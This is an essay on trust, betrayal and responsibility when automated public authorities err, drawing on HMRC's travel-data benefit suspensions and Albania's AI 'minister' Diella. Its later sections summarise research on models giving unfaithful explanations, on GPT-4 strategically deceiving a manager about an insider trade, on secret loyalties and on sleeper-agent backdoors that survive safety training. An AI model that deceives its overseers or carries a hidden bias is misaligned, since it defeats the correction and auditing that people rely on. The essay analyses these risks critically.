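# Betrayal, Blame and Responsibility When AI Authorities Err

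## Trust, reliance, betrayal and responsibility explained

Public bodies now let computer systems make many decisions about people, formally or in practice, such as who receives a benefit, who must repay one and who is suspected of fraud. Such a system is an AI authority in the broad sense, even if it only applies a few fixed rules or compares two lists, without any machine learning. When an AI authority goes wrong on a large scale, people disagree about what kind of wrong it was. Some see a betrayal of those who trusted the authority. Others see a malfunction, meaning a failure to work as designed or intended, which by itself wrongs nobody. People also disagree about who should answer for it: the developers who built the system, the officials who put it to use or kept it in use, or perhaps the system itself. Both disputes depend on a few words that philosophers use more strictly than most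 people do.

### One suspended payment

On 15 October 2025 Sharna Vincent, a mother in the north east of England, received a letter from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. HMRC wrote that it had information that she had left the country. It was stopping her benefit and might reclaim some of what it had already paid. Two years earlier she and her family had booked a trip to Portugal but missed it because of a serious illness. She told the news site The Detail, for its article *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, that she had spent eight weeks in hospital. She said that HMRC "weren't interested" when she rang the helpline to explain this and told them she had worked for the same company for 30 years.

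The letter began with a data match. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared HMRC's list of claimants with information that airlines collect before departure, and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The airline information includes people who booked but never flew. HMRC ran a few checks, then opened enquiries into the people still on the list and suspended their payments at the same time. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, puts the number of claims suspended between August and October 2025 at 23,794. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59 per cent of them, about 14,000, as eligible, and 38 per cent as fraudulent or incorrect. The eligible share may be slightly too high, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their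 residence by telephone without documents. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with an HMRC spokesperson's statement to The Detail that the department was "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate".

The match is a borderline AI authority, because it used no machine learning and HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated system, took each decision to suspend. Officially the match only suggested names, but in practice a name that survived the early checks led straight to a suspension, and HMRC had just removed the most important of those checks. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff had looked each person up in the payroll tax records for signs of continuing work in Britain, and had dropped 12 per cent of the matches as a result. For the full rollout HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the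 end of the process. The check was meant to spare people like someone with 30 years at one employer. The rollout also looked back five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had started. Under the pilot's rules a trip from October 2023 would have been too old to count.

Vincent was angry, and reasonably so. But an emotion fits its object only if the object has the features we attribute to it when we feel that emotion. Fear, for example, fits only something dangerous. It is unclear whether Vincent's anger fits the match, the clerk who opened the enquiry, the people who dropped the payroll check, or HMRC as a whole. It is also unclear whether she should feel betrayed or something milder.

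### Trust and reliance

Discussions of trust usually start from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier complained that moral philosophers had written little about trust, and asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. After someone has poisoned goods on a shop's shelves, for example, customers who no longer trust other people may still have no choice but to buy there, and they can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Trust, on her account, is reliance on another person's good will towards one, whereas mere reliance may rest on habit, fear, greed or anything else that makes behaviour predictable. Trust involves accepting that others could do one harm while not expecting them to.

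The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant is said to have kept such regular habits that his neighbours in Königsberg set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, Baier observed, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. He had made no commitment to them, and his walk expressed no attitude towards them. Her general statement is more careful than later philosophers have tended to remember: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

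Richard Holton wrote in 1994 that to trust someone to do something is to have "a readiness to feel betrayal should it be disappointed", and gratitude if the person comes through (quoted in Stout's *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*). He called this outlook the participant stance, which means treating the other as a party to a relationship, someone whom it makes sense to thank or resent. Mere reliance doesn't require this stance. A trickster relies on his victim to behave in a certain way, and his plan fails if the victim doesn't, but he has no standing to feel betrayed. Holton's view is now close to standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting others requires being vulnerable to them, particularly to betrayal, and relying on them to be competent and willing.

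Baier and Holton distinguish trust from reliance differently, and the difference matters when the trusted party is a machine. For Baier, trusting means relying on the other party's good will, so trust is misplaced from the start if there is none. Holton's account describes the truster's attitude, so someone could take the participant stance towards a computer program and sincerely feel betrayed by it. Philosophers of AI disagree about whether that feeling would fit its object, and Albania's appointment of a virtual minister has made the question a practical one.

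Stout thinks that the standard view misreads Baier by dropping her phrase "or at least let down". He argues that every betrayal is a breach of trust, but many breaches of trust are not betrayals. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down when the defender fails to. A journal editor may feel resentment or annoyance when an author misses an agreed deadline, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, Stout would call that a betrayal because it is a failure of loyalty, a commitment that puts one party ahead of others. On his view, betrayal is possible only in relationships that consist partly of such a commitment.

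Did Vincent trust HMRC in the first place? A parent who claims for a newborn may hear nothing more from HMRC until the child is 16, and many families may simply rely on the money arriving, as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk. But claimants also trust HMRC in the sense Baier suggested, in which one person leaves something valued in another's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. Claimants leave part of the household income with HMRC, which has a legal discretion to suspend payment when a question arises about eligibility. They count on officials to use that discretion with a minimum of care, for instance by looking at what the government already knows before stopping the money. When officials do not, "let down" seems the right description.

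It is harder to establish that Vincent was betrayed. If Stout is correct, HMRC could have betrayed her only if it owed claimants loyalty, and a tax authority is supposed to be impartial between them. One could reply that a state owes its own people something like loyalty, but Stout discusses only the citizen who works against the country, and he leaves open whether citizenship really carries a commitment that one cannot disavow. In the wider, standard usage, a betrayal is any breach of trust that wrongs the person who trusted, and Vincent has a fair claim to the word. Either way, resentment is a fitting response for her, since Stout counts it as one even when a breach of trust is not a betrayal.

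"Malfunction" describes her case less well than one might expect, because the system did what its designers built it to do. The airline data correctly recorded that she had booked to travel, and the match correctly found no return. The unplanned five-year window comes closer to a malfunction, but it only increased the number of people HMRC could treat this way.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

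Holton's participant stance comes from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asked whether blame would be unjustified if determinism, the thesis that prior causes fix everything people do, were true. He approached the question through ordinary feelings. He pointed out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but only in the second case will I feel a certain kind of resentment. We care a great deal about the attitudes that other people's actions display. Strawson called our responses to those attitudes reactive attitudes: resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes them as responses to the quality of people's will, whether good, ill or indifferent.

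Indignation is the same response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the wrongdoer's counterpart to it. All of them rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable regard.

Strawson then sorted the pleas that make us withdraw resentment into two kinds. Some concern the injury: he didn't know, he was pushed, they left him no alternative. Anyone who accepts such a plea still regards the agent as a fully responsible person and concludes only that this injury showed no lack of regard. Others concern the agent: he was under great strain and wasn't himself, he is only a child, he is severely mentally ill. These invite us to suspend reactive attitudes more generally, for a while or for good, and to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. We can still fear or pity him, but we cannot resent him, feel grateful to him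 or forgive him. Strawson wrote that you can fight such a person, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him.

He was writing about human beings, and his second kind of plea concerns a person who lacks capacities that adults normally have. A data match never had those capacities. It bore Vincent neither good will nor ill will, and it was not indifferent to her either, because only something that could have cared can be indifferent in this sense. Taking the objective attitude toward it simply means correcting it, restricting it or switching it off.

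That leaves the people, whom we can resent for disregard even if none of them meant harm. There is decent evidence that they disregarded claimants. HMRC expected beforehand that eligible claimants caught up in the exercise would face a "small additional administrational burden". Those whose recorded destination was in the European Economic Area, which includes Portugal, got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC had drafted it without its own customer specialists and had not tested it. The National Audit Office concluded that a focus on detecting fraud had kept HMRC from considering claimants sufficiently. Strawson noted that we can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as an aid to policy. HMRC seems to have done something like this by handling claimants as risks to process, so that a woman who phoned with reasons could not find anyone to give them to.

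HMRC apologised. Strawson argues that asking forgiveness means partly admitting that one showed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly repudiating that attitude. An organisation apologising for a mere breakdown would have less to admit.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can ask for at least four things, and Vincent's case has a different answer for each.

An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses that agent's character or judgement. The decision to drop the early payroll check came out of a May 2025 workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff. It expressed their judgement of what the exercise could do without, so it is attributable to them. Much less is attributable to the temporary worker who opened Vincent's enquiry under written guidance, and nothing is attributable to the match.

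An agent is answerable when others can ask for its reasons and it owes them a reply. HMRC's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending, wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee in November 2025 to acknowledge the effect on claimants and set out what HMRC was changing. Claimants whose money had stopped got reasons much less readily than Parliament did. Jess Paine, a self-employed lecturer whose benefit HMRC stopped over a postponed work trip to Mexico, told The Detail that she had tried the Home Office and found it impossible to speak to a person there.

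Accountability is the sense of responsibility closest to blame. An accountable agent is one whom others may fittingly blame or sanction, and HMRC's organisation made blame difficult to assign. Its internal auditors found in December 2025 that the exercise had no Senior Responsible Owner (a single named official in charge) and that staff had taken key decisions at too low a level without proper scrutiny. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff had felt empowered to decide at a working level. If so, blame is better directed at whoever set up the operation without putting anyone in charge, even though it could stop thousands of families' income.

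Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay or repair. It can exist without blame, so paying doesn't establish who was at fault. A claimant who was eligible throughout is owed the missing benefit even if the mistake was innocent, and HMRC backdated the payments it restored. Under its existing redress policy, it also offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 this compensation totalled £3,200 for 51 claimants, an average of about £63.

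### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually consider blame fitting only if the agent met two conditions. The agent must have had control over what happened, so that the act was not forced or unavoidable. They must also have known, or should have known, what they were doing and its likely results. Strawson's first kind of plea closely matches these conditions, since it includes "he was pushed", which denies control, and "he didn't know", which denies knowledge. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it results from carelessness.

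HMRC cannot plead ignorance about the cancelled trips. The Home Office had advised it that travel data could not establish residence by themselves, and HMRC understood that the data included intended journeys as well as real ones, which is why the pilot had extra checks. It also knew that payroll records do not cover the self-employed, so even the original safeguard could fail to protect someone in Paine's position. HMRC has a stronger claim to ignorance about the five-year window. The proportion of claimants matched stayed about the same, so there was no obvious sign of the change, though someone could have checked the dates.

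On the question of control, HMRC explained that experienced staff were not available in time. This resembles "they left him no alternative", and it fails, as such pleas often do, because there was an alternative. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending anything, restored the payroll check at the start, and opened 50 cases a week, down from more than 5,000. It could have begun that way in August 2025, or waited. The temporary staff, by contrast, had little control over the process and probably little idea of what was wrong with the data.

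In this case, some people did meet both conditions for the main errors, even if the department's structure makes them hard to name. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody meets both conditions, which they call a responsibility gap. But whether a system compares lists or learns, the people it harms can ask whether anyone betrayed them and who answers for the harm.

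## Albania's virtual minister and the question of betrayal

Albania's government invited people to trust Diella, a computer-generated woman in folk costume whom Prime Minister Edi Rama presented in September 2025 as his minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. HMRC never did this with its data match, and few claimants can have known that it existed. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to fight corruption first. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports Rama's promise that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". He argued that officials favour people they know, and he likes to say that Albanians are a nation of cousins but that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială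 combate (sau ascunde) corupția* relays these remarks from the Spanish newspaper El País.

Anyone who believed him would expect not only reliable software but fair treatment, in a part of government where many Albanians had stopped expecting it. If the system then gave a contract to the wrong firm, they might well say the minister had betrayed them. Whether they would be right depends first on what Diella is, and then on what trust is and why the award went wrong.

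### A minister outside the cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Eight months after the launch, Rama was calling it a minister in his speeches.

The legal documents are more cautiously worded. On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by a decree whose Article 2 makes the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", as translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. DW's translation has "virtual minister" instead of "Ministry", but both versions make Rama responsible. When Begaj decreed the 16 ministers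 of the new cabinet three days later, Diella was not among them. The ministers later swore, each with a hand on the Constitution, to carry out their duty "with responsibility". In the Albanian Government's list of members, published after the ceremony, Diella appears only in Rama's entry, as one of his responsibilities.

Critics object that an AI minister has no basis in Albanian law. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm cannot be. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

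This objection is strong against Diella's title but much weaker against the actual arrangement. If Diella never joined the Council of Ministers, Rama has broken no rule about who may sit there and is simply running a software project with a grand name. But in that case the government misled parliament on 18 September, when it played a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." The government has talked as if Diella could be something other than a minister the constitution forbids or a tool it doesn't cover.

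Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Article 2 makes the prime minister politically answerable but does not settle who would be criminally or financially liable. Hazizaj told DW that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not settle this either. By contrast, a human member of the same cabinet could be accused, removed and heard in her own defence. Special prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders, though she may be innocent, and Digi24 reports that the Constitutional Court disqualified her from her post in February 2026.

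### What Diella has decided so far

Diella has apparently made no procurement decisions. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had any real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, described it as "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Rama said he was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, notes that the government has repeatedly promised human supervision, with elected officials formally retaining control of decisions.

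A year later the plans were only a little clearer. On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement with a video message from Diella, which the public broadcaster covered in a report by Kalemi (2026). 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces much of the script. According to the script, Diella has had more than three million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 documents. Version 4.0, then 17 days old, takes requests in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. These are the government's figures, and they concern certificates and forms. The script is vague about procurement, where Diella's task is to "contribute" to a complete transformation.

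Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid. Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Neither outlet reports any plan for Diella to award contracts.

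For now, Diella is not an AI authority over procurement. It could become one without anyone deciding that it should, as HMRC's data match in effect did. If Albanian officials receive a risk rating for every bidder and rarely depart from it, the ratings will determine who wins, even if an official signs the award.

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under criminal investigation. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that prosecutors have examined 19 of the agency's procurement procedures, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, and allege that the people involved fixed the winners in advance and inflated the prices. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, that connected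 the case with Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director and two owners of technology companies face charges, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had indicted none of them. OCCRP found that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and none of the allegations concerns anything Diella produced.

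### One wrong award with three possible causes

Suppose that a few years from now officials routinely sign what Diella recommends. A regional hospital needs a laundry contractor. The firm that has done the work for ten years bids €1.1 million. A newcomer that meets every requirement offers the same service for €1 million. Diella ranks the old firm first, an official signs, and the contract wrongly goes to that firm. The newcomer gets a letter explaining the decision.

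(a) It may be a data error. The newcomer's virtual file lists a tax debt owed by another company with a similar name. Since firms no longer submit their own papers, nobody at the newcomer has seen the entry.

(b) It may be a learned preference. The system learned to rank bids from past awards, which incumbents usually won, and it now favors incumbents, though nobody asked it to. The letter praises the old firm's delivery plan and does not mention this preference.

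(c) An official, or a company that supplied part of the software, has secretly arranged for the system to favour the old firm. The letter is identical to the one in (b).

The newcomer cannot tell from the letter whether the preference was learned or planted. She can be angry in either case, but she does not know whether to be angry at a person who cheated her or at a process that nobody understood. Philosophers' accounts of trust differ on what has happened to her, mostly because they differ on what trust is based on.

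### Good will

In Annette Baier's account, trust rests on the other party's good will. Karen Jones developed the idea in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), which treats trust as a kind of optimism that the other person's good will and competence extend to the matter at hand. The truster also expects that person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Jones relied mainly on this last element in *Trustworthiness* (2012), where a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to come through.

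On either version, Diella cannot betray the newcomer, whatever the cause, because it has no good or ill will. Its designers could make its rankings respond to bidders' needs, but the newcomer's dependence would then be another input to a calculation, and nothing suggests that the system would treat it as a reason. Any betrayal has to come from people. In (a), a clerk or manager was careless with the files. In (b), officials vouched for reasons they had not checked, which lets bidders down without necessarily betraying them. In (c), the official who planted the bias relied on bidders' trust in order to abuse it, which is betrayal in any ordinary sense.

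Good will is an awkward basis for trust in a procurement office, though, because an official who awarded contracts out of good will towards a bidder would be corrupt. This is the problem of cousins that Rama complains about. Jones's later version fits better, because a bidder wants the official to be moved by the fact that people are counting on a fair procedure.

### Commitment

Katherine Hawley avoided the difficulty by leaving motives out. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), she proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In one of her examples, a person keeps bringing too much lunch to work, and a colleague gets used to eating the leftovers. One day the person is hungrier than usual and eats everything. The colleague may be disappointed, but nobody had committed to feeding him, so there was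 no trust to break. On her account, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment.

Diella's avatar imitated a commitment when it told parliament, "I serve the people who wrote the constitution." Somebody wrote those words for it, and reciting a pledge commits a speaker only if the speaker can make commitments. The ministers took an oath, and Rama took responsibility for Diella's functioning, so the commitments to treat bidders equally, keep accurate records and give honest reasons belong to his government. The government breaks one of them in every variant. In (a) it may have a decent excuse, because no register is perfect. In (b) it has unknowingly broken its commitment to give true reasons. In (c) the official who planted the bias has deliberately broken his own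 oath.

Hawley later argued, in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), that trustworthy people are careful not to take on commitments they cannot meet. On this view, part of the fault arose long before the laundry contract, when the government promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". No procurement system delivers that, so the government was untrustworthy in Hawley's sense when it made the promise, even if it sincerely hoped to keep it.

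### Discretion

Philip Nickel's *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is about doctors, but its account of trust also applies well to a virtual minister. Nickel argues that a clinician who trusts a diagnostic system gives it discretionary authority over some medical question, so that its answer stands within certain limits. The people who build and supply the system invite her to do this, and by doing so they take on obligations. To avoid claiming that a program can itself hold authority, Nickel suggests that these people are the ones who exercise the discretion, through the program.

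In the Albanian example, the official who signs is in the clinician's position, because he relies on Diella's ranking to determine which bid best meets the published criteria. If a data error makes the ranking wrong, the builders have breached his trust only if they told him the files were more accurate than they were. A preference for incumbents is worse. It lies outside the published criteria, so the system has settled a question nobody assigned to it, and those who invited the official's trust must answer for that even if they never noticed. In (c), the planter has used authority that the official granted for another purpose, much as an embezzler uses entrusted money.

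The newcomer fits Nickel's account less neatly, because bidders have to accept whatever system the state runs, while doctors usually have some say in whether to use a tool. On that account, she trusts the official, who trusts the builders, and a betrayal by the builders reaches her through the official.

### The unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) is the only one of these accounts on which Diella could betray anyone. Nguyen describes a form of trust in which people rely on something and stop asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People trust their calendars and search engines in the same way, and Nguyen thinks they must, because nobody has time to check everything. Something trusted in this way works almost like a part of oneself, so its failure can feel like betrayal, much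 as people feel betrayed by their own memory.

The official who has stopped checking Diella's rankings trusts it in this sense, and it betrays him in all three variants. The cause makes little difference except to how long he takes to notice. The newcomer may never have trusted Diella, in which case it has harmed her without betraying her.

Nguyen also warns of a kind of gullibility in which people build outside resources into their thinking too hastily. This warning may be the most practical point in the debate for Albania. EUISS reports that 88 per cent of Albanians are online but only 32 per cent have basic digital skills, so the population is badly placed to question a system its prime minister has described as incorruptible.

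| Account of trust | (a) Data error | (b) Concealed preference | (c) Planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good will (Baier, Jones) | No betrayal; some official was careless | Officials let bidders down by vouching for unchecked reasons | Betrayal by the official who planted it |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Government breaks a commitment, perhaps excusably | Government breaks its commitment to give true reasons | An official deliberately breaks his oath |
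| Discretion (Nickel) | A breach only if the builders overstated the files' accuracy | Builders answer for a system that went beyond its remit | The planter abuses authority meant for another purpose |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The system betrays whoever had stopped checking it | The same, and harder to notice | The same, alongside the planter's own wrong |

Nguyen's verdicts conflict with the others less than they seem to. When someone's memory fails, he is let down by something he depended on, but nobody has wronged him. Similarly, Nguyen explains why the official feels betrayed by Diella but doesn't show that Diella wronged him.

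### Whether anyone can trust an AI

Mark Ryan would say that the newcomer and the official both relied on Diella without trusting it. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), he criticised the European Commission's expert group on AI for asking people to develop trust in AI systems, and argued from three kinds of theory that people cannot trust them. Affective theories such as Jones's require the trusted party to have emotional states, which AI lacks. Normative theories concern what the trusted party ought to do, and they require something that others can hold responsible, which Ryan thinks AI is not. Rational theories define trust as a prediction, based on evidence, that the other party will perform. AI systems can meet that definition, but Ryan replies that such a prediction is only reliance.

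He also worried that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat software as a person and draws responsibility away from those who make and use it. The Diella project supports the first point. In the November 2026 video, the avatar claimed to have "felt valued" when the prime minister asked it to appear. A government that scripts feelings for its software encourages people to take Holton's participant stance towards it. The evidence on the second point is mixed, because people have not been so easily distracted from who is responsible. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, objecting that Diella had her face and voice without her consent. The government denies misusing her likeness.

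Duncan Pritchard, an epistemologist, argued in 2026 that generative AI is untrustworthy. Taken at face value, this claim differs from Ryan's. We call a liar untrustworthy because he is capable of honesty, but when we call a ladder untrustworthy we only mean that it may break. On Hawley's theory, something without commitments is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The weaker sense, that the system may fail, is enough for practical purposes. If a generative system can produce a persuasive letter about a delivery plan whether or not the plan made any difference, officials should not sign the letter just because it is persuasive.

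Juri Viehoff takes the opposite side from Ryan, though cautiously. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would serve us best. Viehoff wants the concept to separate trust from reliance, explain how people behave, fit the emotions that go with trust, and make sense of distrust. He then compares theories that reserve trust for agents with theories that extend it to other things. He suggests that the usual arguments against extending it are not decisive, and that their supporters have overlooked a drawback, which is that people who cannot trust an AI system cannot properly distrust it either.

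That matters to Albanians who want to say they distrust Diella. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, warned that if the system running such tools lacks integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power. On Ryan's view, she can call Diella unreliable and distrust the government, but it would be a mistake to distrust Diella itself. Little is lost in this case, because the government behind the avatar has made promises and is the better target. Viehoff's point has more force where no such body is within reach, such as when a system's makers have gone out of business. There seems little harm in letting people say they distrust a system, as long as they still hold its makers responsible. Claims of betrayal need more care than claims of distrust, because to say that someone betrayed us is to accuse them of a wrong.

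### Two doubts about betrayal as the test

The discussion so far has used betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance. Stout ties betrayal more narrowly to loyalty, which changes several of the conclusions. A procurement office, like a tax authority, owes people equal treatment rather than loyalty. On Stout's view, then, the newcomer is let down by the data error and the concealed preference but not betrayed, though she is entitled to be angry. The official who planted the bias may not have betrayed her either. If he owed loyalty to anyone, it was to the state he served, and he betrayed the state by putting the old firm's interests first.

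This seems right, and it explains better than the standard view why the public feels betrayed by corruption in procurement, even though the losing bidders are harmed most directly. The public had a claim to an official who was on its side, whereas the bidders' claim was to fairness.

A second doubt concerns Holton's proposal that trusting partly consists in being ready to feel betrayed. This readiness may often accompany trust without defining it. A parent may lend a teenager the car and trust her to bring it back by midnight, knowing that he will be only briefly annoyed if she is late. A jealous husband may always be ready to feel betrayed because he does not trust his wife. If trust and the readiness to feel betrayed can each exist without the other, then Diella's inability to betray anyone does not prove that nobody can trust it. Ryan's conclusion would then depend on his other arguments,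 about emotion and responsibility. The same doubt applies to treating a feeling of betrayal as proof that there was trust, so experiments that measure such feelings need careful reading.

### When the stated reasons conceal the real ones

The concealed preference in (b) is the hardest variant to name. "Betrayal" seems too strong for a system without a will, but "malfunction" is not obviously right either, because the training process worked as such processes do. It found patterns in past decisions and repeated them, and one of those patterns was favouring incumbents. The government intended bids to be judged on their merits, and they were not. One could stretch "malfunction" to cover that failure, but the word would still not account for the letter.

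The letter also causes a separate harm. European procurement law, with which Albania has pledged to align its own, entitles a losing bidder to ask why it lost, and the reasons let it appeal. Appeals have evidently worried some people in Albania, since prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his challenges to more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A letter that praises a delivery plan that made no difference to the decision defeats an appeal much less visibly, because the newcomer will spend her money disputing that plan.

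Language models do produce explanations of this sort. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models began to choose the first option more often, including when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested models that write out long chains of reasoning. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of those cases.

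Neither experiment shows a model trying to hide anything. The process that generates an explanation may lack good access to what caused the answer, as people often do when they explain their own choices. If that happened in (b), the letter is a confabulation. It misleads the newcomer, but "malfunction" describes it fairly well, and the blame goes to whoever presented a guess as a statement of reasons.

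Other evidence is more troubling. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulated company. It received an insider tip that it knew its managers would not allow it to use. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway and usually gave its manager some other reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to deceive. In September 2026 Reuters reported deception in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, a much more capable model whose release OpenAI has shelved. A procurement system that deceived in this way might cite the delivery plan in its letter because citing incumbency would have prompted a correction.

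In that case "malfunction" is too weak a word, whether or not the system has a mind. When a machine merely breaks, its owners can examine its outputs to help find out what went wrong. But those outputs are unreliable evidence if they change in response to what the examiners would object to, and asking the system to explain itself may make matters worse. "Deception" is a fair word for this if it means only that the system produces false beliefs in people in a way that depends on what they would otherwise do. Using the word in this sense does not imply that we should resent the system, so we can describe a harmful deception and still take Strawson's objective attitude towards its source.

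The system, which produced the letter, may have deceived the newcomer in (b). The government certainly breached the newcomer's trust, because it said Diella's decisions would be auditable and then sent out a letter that no auditor had tested.

### Who betrays when somebody plants a bias

In (c) the system works as the planter intended. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, use the term "secret loyalties" for AI systems that appear to serve an institution but really serve one person or a small group. They were worried about seizures of power, but a system that secretly rigs a laundry contract is a small-scale example. Such a bias could be hard to remove even if somebody suspected it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to have hidden behaviours and found that standard safety training often failed to remove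 them.

Unless an AI system can understand and accept people's trust, the betrayer is whoever planted the bias, and the system is the tool. The word "loyalty" suggests a comparison with a double agent, who betrays the service that employs him. A mole who joins an intelligence service to spy on it is also a traitor, even though he never had any loyalty to it, because he accepted his colleagues' trust while knowing that he would abuse it. Diella's lack of an earlier loyalty therefore does not rule out betrayal, but it never accepted anyone's trust. Other people offered its services, wrote its speeches and asked the public to believe in it. Whether an AI could itself deserve blame is a separate question, which a dispute over an airline's chatbot raises more directly.

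Whether there was a betrayal depends on who the planter is. An official betrays the state and the public, on both Stout's narrow view and the broad one. A software company that works inside the government's systems has at least broken a contract, and it may have betrayed the officials who gave it access. A rival bidder who managed it from outside would betray no one, since nobody had trusted him with anything. He would still have cheated the newcomer just as badly, and she would have the same letter and the same loss.

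Rama would not betray anyone by failing to know about a planted bias, but he would have to answer for it under Article 2. His ignorance would excuse him only if he had taken reasonable care. The allegations against AKSHI's leaders are relevant to whether he did. If a court upholds them, people at the agency were fixing winners in advance without any help from AI. A government that knew of such allegations and still let the agency build and check the new system alone would be careless with other people's trust, even if nobody planted a bias.

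Rama has also said of Diella, "She is my daughter, and she is very loyal to her father," a remark Nicole Anliker reported for a Swiss newspaper. The avatar told parliament that its loyalty was mathematical. Rama was presumably joking, but a procurement system that really was loyal to him would be an open version of variant (c), and it would harm equal treatment just as much. Bidders would at least know about the loyalty and could refuse to trust the system, a choice they don't have when the loyalty is secret.

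## The autonomous weapon and the responsibility gap

If a procurement system like Diella learned from past awards to favour incumbents, nobody would have chosen that preference, and perhaps nobody would know about it. Some philosophers expect learning machines to cause more and more harms like this, and so to create more responsibility gaps.

In a responsibility gap, even an investigator who knew everything would find nobody to blame. An unidentified culprit therefore doesn't create a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, even if nobody ever finds out who it was. Not every harm without a culprit leaves a gap, either. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but as Da Silva notes in *Responsibility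 Gaps* (2024), everyone in the debate agrees that it would be unreasonable to expect to find such a person.

### The soldiers who surrendered

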